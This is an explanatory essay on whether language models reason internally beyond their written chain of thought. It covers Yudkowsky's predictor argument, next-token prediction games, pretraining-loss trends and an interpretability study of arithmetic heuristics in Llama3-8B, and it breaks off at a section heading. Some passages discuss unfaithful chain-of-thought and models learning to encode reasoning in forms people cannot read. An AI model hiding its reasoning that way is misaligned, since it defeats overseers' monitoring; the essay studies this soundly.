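# Heuristics, Shortcuts and the Reversal Curse as Evidence Against Hidden Reasoning in Language Models

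## What is the dispute about?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of human text to predict how a text continues. People use these models to answer questions, write software and do mathematics, but researchers disagree about what happens inside them when they answer correctly. Some think the models reason internally in ways their written output does not show, and that this reasoning goes beyond what people can do. Others think most of what looks like reasoning comes from many simple rules and associations.

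By 2026 both sides could cite evidence. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's model Claude, the latest of hundreds of open problems solved by AI since September. But *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the inner workings of four models doing sums such as 226 − 68 and found a collection of simple rules and no general method of subtraction. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts reported failures into a taxonomy. They include errors in basic arithmetic, errors that appear after a small change to a familiar problem, and the "reversal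 curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer a question that starts from B.

The dispute is about how language models arrive at their answers; hardly anyone disputes the results themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presents both sides. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agreed that models do better on reasoning tasks when they write out intermediate steps, but said the steps need not match what happens inside the model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model behind the geometry result "is reasoning like a human would".

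### Three claims in one

The *hidden-reasoning claim* is that models reason in their internal activations (the numbers they compute between input and output), beyond what their text shows, at a level that exceeds human reasoning. One source for it is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. He argues that the difficulty of predicting human text does not stop at the human level, and that it would be surprising if models that learn to do it ended up thinking the way people do. He also concedes that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was in many ways still not as smart as a human. His argument is therefore about the direction in which training pushes models, and it would take a further step to conclude that present models already reason beyond the human level.

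The claim has three parts, and each can be true or false separately:

- **Internal reasoning.** Models carry out reasoning of several steps in their activations.
- **Hiddenness.** That reasoning does not show in the text they write.
- **Superiority.** It surpasses human reasoning.

A model that works out an intermediate result in its activations and then writes it down reasons internally but hides nothing. A model that adds two numbers, including the carry, without writing out the steps does have hidden reasoning, but a ten-year-old can do the same addition. A model can also surpass nearly everyone by writing hundreds of pages of sound argument that include every important step. Because of this last possibility, the mathematical results do not settle the dispute. They are strong evidence that models are superior in some sense, but much weaker evidence that the superior part of their reasoning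 is hidden.

The hidden-reasoning claim is about reasoning that a model never wrote as text, either because it answered straight away or because the steps it wrote were not the ones that produced the answer. It is not about text that a company withholds. Since 2024 OpenAI has not published the raw text that its reasoning models write before they answer, and Quanta Magazine reports the same policy at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

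There is some evidence that a model's written steps do not reflect how it reaches its answers. A lab at Arizona State University under Subbarao Kambhampati replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps of several open models had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati concludes that there is probably no chain of reasoning for the text to report. His working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching, and that the written words help the model retrieve an answer. But both experiments are also consistent with hidden reasoning, since a model could reason internally without the text reflecting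 it, so they do not settle whether models reason.

### What happens between a question and an answer

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a number. In Llama3-8B, the main model in the arithmetic study, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so "36 + 47 =" is four tokens.

For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a running representation of what it has computed at that position so far. Researchers call it the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 4,096 numbers in each list and 32 *layers*, the successive stages of processing. A layer leaves the list in place and adds two corrections to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

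$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the representation of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the correction from the layer's attention heads, and $f_i^{l}$ is the correction from its feed-forward network (also called an MLP).

An *attention head* brings in information from other positions. In "36 + 47 =", the model must produce the answer at the equals sign, which by itself carries no information about 36 or 47, so attention heads must copy that information there. The feed-forward network, which consists of thousands of *neurons*, then processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current representation and adds a fixed vector to the representation in proportion to that number. A neuron that is active only when some pattern is present therefore shifts the representation in the same direction every time the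 pattern appears.

After the last layer, the model converts the representation at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. If the model answers correctly, the token "83" has the highest logit. A single run from input to logits is called a *forward pass*.

A forward pass has a fixed length. In a 32-layer model, the representation passes through 64 sublayers in sequence (one attention and one feed-forward per layer), whether the question is 2 + 2 or an open problem in number theory. Each sublayer can do an enormous number of computations in parallel, but a chain of steps in which each needs the previous result has to fit within those 64 sublayers.

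A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. Each token it produces is added to the end of the input, and the next forward pass processes that token from the first layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the attention heads in a given layer read only what the current and earlier positions held after the layer just below. A head in layer 10 therefore cannot read a result that an earlier position reached in layer 30. That result can get back to the first layer only as a written token.

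A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes as intermediate steps before its answer. A model that writes "6 + 7 = 13, carry the 1" can use the 13 and the carried 1 as input for everything that follows. Prompts asking for such steps came into use in 2022. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first of the *reasoning models*. These are language models that developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought on their own. A model can therefore reason in two places: in the activations of a single forward pass, and in the text it writes and reads back. The hidden-reasoning claim is mostly about the activations.

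### Four ways to get a sum right

Suppose a model correctly answers "36 + 47 =" with 83. It could have reached that answer in several ways, and we cannot tell which it used from the answer alone.

An *algorithm* is a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer for every input of its kind. Column addition is an example. To add 36 and 47, you add 6 and 7 to get 13, write the 3 and carry the 1, then add 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, which makes 83. The same few instructions work for any pair of two-digit numbers and for longer numbers.

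*Memorisation* means storing the answers one by one. There are 90 two-digit numbers and so 8,100 ordered pairs, few enough for a large network to store. A model that relied entirely on these stored answers could answer 36 + 47 only if that exact sum had appeared in its training text.

A *heuristic* is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favours certain answers, without carrying out the whole task. Two examples are "if one number ends in 6 and the other in 7, their sum ends in 3" and "a number in the thirties plus a number in the forties gives something from 70 to 88". Neither rule calculates the sum, but together they leave only 73 and 83. A third rule, "if the last digits add up to ten or more, the answer here is at least 80", leaves 83. In a *bag of heuristics*, many such rules each add a little support for certain answers, and the answer with the most total support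 is chosen. Nikankin and colleagues think they found this mechanism in language models. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B raises the logits of the numbers from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar data but fails when conditions change. For example, a set of worksheets might print two possible answers beside each sum, such as 73 and 83, with the larger one always correct. A pupil who notices this can get full marks without adding. On new worksheets where the larger answer is correct only half the time, a pupil who still relies on this pattern will get about half the answers right.

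People often confuse heuristics with shortcuts, but the difference is important in this dispute. The rule about last digits is a heuristic that holds for all whole numbers, whereas the rule about the larger answer is a shortcut that held only for one publisher's worksheets. Finding heuristics inside a model therefore does not show that the model relies on accidents of its training data, and it does not by itself predict where the model will fail.

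### An old suspicion

The worry that a right answer may come from the wrong method is much older than language models, and its standard example also concerns addition. In the early 1900s a Berlin teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of thirteen found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who knew the answer, as he reports in *Clever Hans*. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, and neither heard the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right in these tests, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated each test with the sum known to them.

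Tests with large blinders gave the same result. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue, a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Hans could not add, but he could read movements so small that the people making them did not notice them.

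More than a century later, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, raised the same suspicion about language models. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model could do well on the standard training set, MNLI, by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This rule gave the right answer for 2,158 training examples and the wrong one for only 261. Two narrower versions, which required the second sentence to be an unbroken string of words or a complete grammatical unit from the first, applied to fewer examples but were right about 95% of the time, against 89% for the broad rule. The researchers therefore built a test set, HANS, in which half the examples break the rules. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although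 it contains every word of the second sentence.

All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested had scored well on MNLI. On the HANS examples where the rules give the wrong answer, most accuracies were under 10%, against 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest model, got every example wrong in which the subject and object swap places. But BERT had done well in another researcher's tests of subject–verb agreement, which require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to the training set, which did too little to make the models use the grammatical information they had. Adding HANS-like examples to the training made the failures less severe.

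Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". In their simplest demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify these pictures equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes. No test on pictures with the original arrangement could have revealed this. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

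These older networks are poor evidence about what a model does in 2026. They were small by later standards, researchers had trained or tuned each of them for a single task, and none of them wrote a chain of thought. The experimental design is still useful. It is similar to Pfungst's, in that researchers keep the task, remove the cue, and check whether the performance stays.

### When a finding counts against the claim

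Pfungst's result was decisive for a reason that one can state exactly. A finding counts against a claim only so far as the finding would be less likely if the claim were true. In the notation of probability, with $C$ for the claim and $F$ for the finding:

$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\text{not } C \mid F)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The left side is the odds on the claim after the finding. The first fraction on the right is the odds before it, and the second is the factor by which the finding multiplies them. If Hans could add as reliably as his 29 out of 31 suggested, a score of 3 out of 31 would be almost impossible. If he was following a cue that the experimenters had removed, that score is about what we would expect. The factor is therefore tiny, enough to reject the claim that Hans could add.

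Most findings about language models are not like that. Suppose someone thinks the hidden-reasoning claim is as likely as not, and a finding has a 90% probability if the claim is false. If the finding has only a 10% probability when the claim is true, it should lower that person's confidence in the claim from 50% to 10%. If it has an 80% probability when the claim is true, it should lower their confidence only to about 47%. Even a striking, well-established finding can therefore be weak evidence against the claim.

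The factor can also differ from one part of the claim to another. Evidence that a model adds two numbers by heuristics is relevant to whether it reasons internally, at least about sums, but has little to do with whether its chain of thought is faithful. How much a failure counts as evidence depends largely on whether a model can contain a sound method and still get the answer wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives some reason to think it can, tracing errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones in the same model. Someone who saw only the misplaced brackets would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model had no sound mechanism for the task.

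## Why would a text predictor reason better than the people who wrote the text?

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that a language model need not be limited to the cleverness of the people who wrote most of its training text. ("GPT" is OpenAI's name for its language models, and he uses it loosely for models of that kind.) His argument concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

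### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining the model receives a stretch of real text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this with the token that did come next, and adjusts the network so that this token would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each token is its *loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

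The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Human ability is not part of the formula, so training pushes the model towards better predictions whether or not any person could make them.

Yudkowsky then argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. One line might be "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. The model processes the line from left to right, so to reliably assign a high probability to 89 after 8633, it has to factor 8633. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, and 89 is the 24th. If the primes had 300 digits each, the writer's computer could still multiply them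 in an instant, but no publicly known method could recover them from the product in any practical time.

The smaller factor of 8633 cannot be above 92, and there are 24 primes below that. A model that recognised the list but could not factor might spread its probability evenly over those 24 primes, for a loss of about 3.2 on that token. A model that could factor would have a loss near zero, so training favours factoring even though the person who made the list never factored anything.

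Yudkowsky's other examples are less clear-cut but closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, so predicting it well requires anticipating the result. A person may spend an hour writing a rap verse that the model has to predict with one forward pass per token. People also make mistakes, but a model that predicts a given writer's mistakes need not be as error-prone as the writer, just as an actress who plays a clumsy person need not be clumsy. He concludes that predicting text is different from being human and harder, and that models that learn to do it would probably not think as people do.

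### From the task to the trained model

His critics mostly accept that text prediction does not limit a model to human-level reasoning. The hidden-reasoning claim also requires that trained models have passed that level, and have done so in their activations.

Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously will not predict the list of primes once they are of any significant size. So in his best example, the training rewards an ability that the model does not acquire. One likely reason is that factoring a large number takes a long chain of steps, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Another is that the reward is tiny. If one training token in a million came from such a list, perfect factoring would lower the average loss by about 0.000003, and a network of limited size would lower its loss more by learning almost anything else.

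One critic commenting under the post argued more generally that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function favours. Lottery players, for example, would gain a great deal from predicting the winning numbers but cannot do it.

The same critic objected to comparing the two tasks at all, arguing that human brains also predict the input from their senses. Perfectly predicting every signal from the retina would require understanding everything a person could ever see, including, for a physicist at a particle collider, the readings that reveal a new particle. Both tasks are unlimited in difficulty, so we cannot judge which system is cleverer by comparing how hard the tasks are. The useful comparison is of the data that people and models receive, how each is built, and how much computation each can use.

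Limited capacity also matters for the argument about errors, because a model would waste it by trying to predict a writer's random slips. Systematic errors are worth predicting, but the way to do so with the least computation is often to carry out the same faulty procedure that the writer used. For example, the easiest way to predict the answers of a pupil who always forgets to carry the 1 is to add without carrying. In such cases the pressure to predict would make the model's internal processing more like human thought, the opposite of what Yudkowsky expected.

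It also matters whether a model does its best reasoning when it reasons as the writer would or when it works out what the writer will say. A model continuing a mathematician's proof might find the next step much as the mathematician would. Its best reasoning would then be a reconstruction of human reasoning, and we would have no special reason to expect it to go far beyond the best authors. Or it might do further work around that reconstruction, inferring from a few lines who is writing, what they know and where they will go wrong. Yudkowsky thinks this further work is harder. He compares it to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which a predictor doesn't do by being like a handaxe. One participant in the discussion expected a mixture, in which models found some methods for themselves because they help prediction and absorbed others from text in which people were already using them.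 We can't settle this by arguing from the task, because either kind of model could have the same loss.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant to rebut only the argument that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the text. A later reviewer still objected that the post's title and closing line make a claim about what models are, while its examples support only a claim about what the training task is. A defender read the post as claiming that training still pushes a model to improve once it has human-level skill. This last reading seems right, and it is enough to refute the assumption of a human ceiling, though it doesn't establish how far any particular model has got.

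### People against models at guessing the next token

Researchers can at least measure whether models predict text better than people do. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which players worked through a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They guessed the most likely next token, and saw the right answer before guessing the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, got 56% right on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion, beat every player.

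Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The comparison may be partly unfair to people, who do not naturally read in tokens. When the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably, but this filter also removed many rare names, where models benefit from their wide knowledge.

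Guessing the top token is still not quite what models train to do, since they give a probability to every token. The usual score for that is *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. No person can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked for comparisons. A player saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small model, GPT-2-small, and stated how much likelier one was than the other. From such ratios one can recover the probability $h(y \mid c)$ that a person gives to the true token $y$ after context $c$:

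$$h(y \mid c) = \left( \sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)} \right)^{-1}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $x$, including $y$ itself. Suppose only three tokens were possible, and a player thought one wrong token was half as likely as the true one and the other a quarter as likely. The sum would be 1 + ½ + ¼, so the player's probability for the true token would be 4/7, or 57%. In practice the researchers estimated the sum from a few tokens that GPT-2-small proposed, and corrected for how it chose them.

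Fifty-four people played this second game, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons. People did worse than GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. This result agrees with the first game's but is weaker evidence, because players could choose only among eleven levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to follow, and the method heavily penalizes anyone whose stated probabilities are too extreme.

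Superhuman prediction doesn't imply superhuman reasoning, since GPT-2-small predicted text better than people do but could not write competently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires the right probability for every plausible one. Much of what improves those probabilities doesn't affect whether the text makes sense, such as how often a site uses a certain phrase, which spelling an author prefers, or how common a surname is. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models can store more general knowledge than people, which may account for some of their lead in prediction, and that a better predictor may still be poor at planning.

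The experiments therefore confirm Yudkowsky's point that text prediction does not stop at the human level, using models that nobody would credit with deep thought. They also weaken the inference from better prediction to better reasoning, because a model can predict text better than people do through broad knowledge and a good sense of frequencies.

### What falling loss is evidence of

GPT-2-small is very old, and a much lower loss might require abilities that a moderately low one does not. Once a model knows the common phrases and how often names appear, removing its remaining errors may take some reasoning. This is the most viable version of the argument in 2026.

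*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (November 2026), gives the best public data. It reports the average loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models on the company's own code that they did not train on. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make productive use of a chain of thought. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

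Pachocki thinks that most new abilities emerge from progress on this one number, and that later training mainly draws them out. He also says that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. That makes the pattern striking but hard to test, because a theory that links abilities to loss only after they appear could fit many different histories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together but doubts that this shows one caused the other, because nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period.

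Prediction has also begun to improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that two years of ordinary research and delayed increases in scale, arriving together, would explain the jump. OpenAI likewise attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. Models already predicted text far better than the human players in the 2022 games and were still improving quickly, so the pressure that Yudkowsky described still applied.

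Loss is useful for testing the hidden-reasoning claim because a model predicts each token of the test text in a single forward pass, without writing notes first, so any reasoning that lowers the loss must take place in the activations. But recalling facts there can also lower the loss, and the loss alone cannot separate the two. OpenAI gives no human score on its code, so a loss of 0.76 cannot be compared with a programmer's. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, because some of what a programmer types, such as a variable name, is a free choice that reasoning could not predict.

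Loss also misses most of what happened between 2023 and 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki with the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, in which a higher capability score means better results across many benchmarks:

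| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below o1 and o3. The main difference is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

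Much of these models' gain in reasoning therefore came with text that they wrote and read back. The text may not have contained every important step, since reinforcement learning may also have improved the processing between the words. But the result is roughly what one would expect if language models did their hard thinking in writing.

### The opposite expectation: thinking in plain sight

When chain-of-thought prompting was still new, some alignment researchers already expected models that learn only from human text to do their hard thinking in steps that people can read.

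The expectation rests partly on the limited length of a forward pass. Its defenders compare a single pass to human intuition, which can be very good at recognising a situation but cannot carry out a long plan. If a problem needs more dependent steps than a pass can hold, the model has to write some of them down. It has learned to do this only from human text, which contains many worked solutions but none in a private code that is useful to a model and meaningless to us. A model that predicts such text will write steps that help people, and will benefit from them for much the same reasons. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites theoretical work consistent with this, in which models can learn some tasks with several dependent steps only when the training text spells out each step.

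If a future model could carry out a dangerous plan entirely within its forward passes, an earlier and weaker model could probably have carried out the same plan with the help of written steps. So the first models with any given ability would tend to write out their reasoning, even if later ones did not need to.

Critics answered that human text often contains the results of thinking but not the steps that led to them. An answer sheet for a mathematics test, for example, lists the answers without the working. To predict it, a model has to get from question to answer with no written steps, so pretraining rewards doing in one pass what took the author many steps. Yudkowsky's rap verse illustrates the same point, which is probably the best reason to think that pretraining develops hidden reasoning in particular, rather than general skill. How much hidden reasoning a model learns depends on how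 much fits into its layers.

Another objection was that readable steps may not work as they appear to. In one automatically written example for a prompt, a car covers a distance in 20 hours at 60 km/h and has to cover it in 10. The solution gives the required speed as 360 km/h, six times as fast, when the car only needs to go twice as fast. A prompt containing this and another incorrect solution could still produce better results than some prompts that people had written. The incorrect solutions may have helped by showing the model what kind of question to expect and how to set out an answer. This did not worry defenders much, because the bad reasoning was in the prompt. A model that wrote absurd steps itself and got better answers because of them would have counted against their view, but they had not seen one.

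They limited their argument to models trained purely to predict text, and warned that reinforcement learning could teach a model to leave itself information in a form that people would not recognise. They also granted that a sufficiently powerful network would surpass people in everything within a single pass. By 2024 the reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* was calling the question of a purely text-trained model academic, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

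Both limits apply in 2026. Reasoning models owe their long chains of thought to reinforcement learning, and pretraining is improving quickly again. draganover (2026) reports in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without showing it in their chain of thought. Lower loss thus seems to bring more unwritten reasoning, which supports part of Yudkowsky's expectation. But a model can gain a great deal of it and still reason less well in one pass than a person with time and paper.

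## What did researchers find inside a model doing arithmetic?

A falling loss suggests that models do more and more within a forward pass, but researchers have to look at the activations to find out what the models are doing. Simple sums are a convenient place to start because people know several ways to do them, every answer is easy to check, and some models produce the answer as a single token, so they have to compute all of it in one forward pass.

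Nikankin and colleagues studied four models without any extra arithmetic training: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained only a four-token problem, such as their running example, "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and the answer also had to be a single token, which in the Llama models allows anything up to 1,000. For division, only the whole-number part of the answer counted.

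The models differed a great deal in how often they were right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores overstate how well the two weaker models divide, because half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0. The researchers wanted to find out how a model gets arithmetic right, so they studied only problems that it had answered correctly. The results below are for Llama3-8B unless another model is named.

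### Which parts of the model matter

The first tool was *activation patching*, which means replacing one component's activation with its value from another input to see how much the answer depends on it. The researchers ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the output of every attention head and feed-forward network. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and swapped in a single stored output. If the model became less confident of 158, or more inclined to answer 38, that component mattered. They scored the effect with a formula that simplifies to

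$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Here $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other problem (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. A swap that changes nothing scores 0. If a swap halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38, both ratios equal 2 and the score is 1.

Only a few attention heads mattered. One head in layer 16 copies the first number to the equals sign, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. Before that, the first feed-forward network adds some facts about each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68.

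The feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then process the information that has reached the equals sign. To find where the answer appears, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read it from the running representation at each position and layer. The classifiers succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 on.

These heads and feed-forward networks make up the *circuit*, the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on the task. To test whether they had found enough of it, Nikankin and colleagues ablated everything else, fixing each remaining component at its average over many arithmetic problems. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

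$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. It is measured with only the circuit intact ($c$), with every component averaged ($\emptyset$), and with the whole model intact ($M$). The last is always 1, because the model gets these problems right. If averaging everything gave 0.5 and the circuit alone gave 0.98, faithfulness would be (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.96.

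Nikankin and colleagues found an average score of 0.96 across the four operations. Subtraction scored 0.98 with six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. They take the average to mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This slightly overstates the result, because the score depends on how high the correct answer's logit is, not on how often that answer ranks first. A problem can score 0.98 even when another number has a slightly higher logit, in which case the model would get it wrong.

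Patching single neurons narrowed the search further. High faithfulness requires only about 200 neurons in each layer from the middle of the model onwards, roughly 1.5% of the total, or 3,200 for each operation. Around 45% of the important neurons for one operation are unique to it, so the researchers treated each of the four operations as having its own circuit.

### How a neuron acts as a rule

Nikankin and colleagues recorded the activation of one neuron, number 12,439 in layer 24, for every pair of numbers and found that it was high when a subtraction had a result between 150 and 180. They then took the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the representation and converted it straight into logits, as if it were the model's final output (a technique called the logit lens). The vector raised the logits of the answers from 150 to 180. In effect, the neuron applies the rule "if the result of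 this subtraction is between 150 and 180, favour those answers".

A rough idea of the two numbers is usually enough to determine whether the result falls in the neuron's range, so the neuron can help to find the result before the model has worked it out exactly. For example, a number in the 220s minus a number near 70 is around 155. More precise information is needed only when the result is near the edges of the range.

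The researchers sorted the rules into five types:

- **Range.** A number or the result lies within a certain interval, as in the neuron above.
- **Modulo.** A number or the result leaves a certain remainder. One neuron in layer 29 is active when a difference is a multiple of 8, and it favours answers such as 192 and 384.
- **Digit pattern.** A number or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
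- **Identical numbers.** The two numbers are equal. In subtraction, a neuron of this type favours 0.
- **Multiple results.** The neuron favours two to four unrelated answers. This type occurs only in division.

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers. They often do not favour any sensible answer, and appear to supply information that neurons in later layers use. The rules therefore form short chains as well as acting in parallel.

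Several rules together can give 158, though no single rule does. The weights in this table are invented to show the principle; the real model has many more neurons, each with a small effect.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 (+2) | Ends in 8 (+1.5) | Tens digit is 5 (+1) | Between 130 and 160 (+1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | **5.5** |
| 153 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
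| 168 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 148 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 258 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

All four rules apply to "226 − 68 =", and 158 is the only number that fits all four. Its lead of 1.5 over 153 makes it about 4.5 times as probable. The rules also overlap, so 158 would still win by 4.5 to 3.5 without the rule about the tens digit. But it would tie with every other number from 150 to 159 if the rule about ending in 8 were removed.

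### Do the rules do the work?

A neuron can follow a neat pattern without contributing much to the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues had to show that these patterns matter.

The researchers began by using a program to classify all the important neurons. For a rule that should apply to 5,000 problems, for example, the program took the 5,000 problems on which a neuron was most active or most strongly supported the right answer, and checked how many of them the rule covered. If the rule covered at least 60%, the program labeled the neuron with that rule, and a neuron could have several labels. The program classified 91% of the important neurons this way, but the standard is loose, since up to 40% of a neuron's top problems can fall outside its rule. Experiments that removed neurons provide stronger evidence.

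In one experiment, the researchers switched off every neuron labelled with a given rule, then tested the model on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on the second. The researchers say it didn't fall further because some neurons miss many of the problems their rule should cover, and because rules of other types also help the model solve each problem, as in the invented example.

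In the other experiment, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to each sum and removed neurons with those labels. In all four models, this hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So despite the loose standard, the labels are good enough to predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

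That result is also the best evidence against a second, more general method elsewhere in the model. If Pythia had a separate procedure for subtraction, it should have kept producing right answers after the rules were removed. Nikankin and colleagues therefore consider such a procedure unlikely. But the experiment cannot rule out a general method that uses the same neurons, because removing those neurons would disable it too.

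The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons had matching rules in the problems it got wrong, but total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. Either the matching neurons did not activate as they should have, or they added too little support for the right answer. In the invented example, the first case would be like the neurons for "ends in 8" not activating on 226 − 68. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the model lacks relevant rules for the problem.

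### How the rules develop during training

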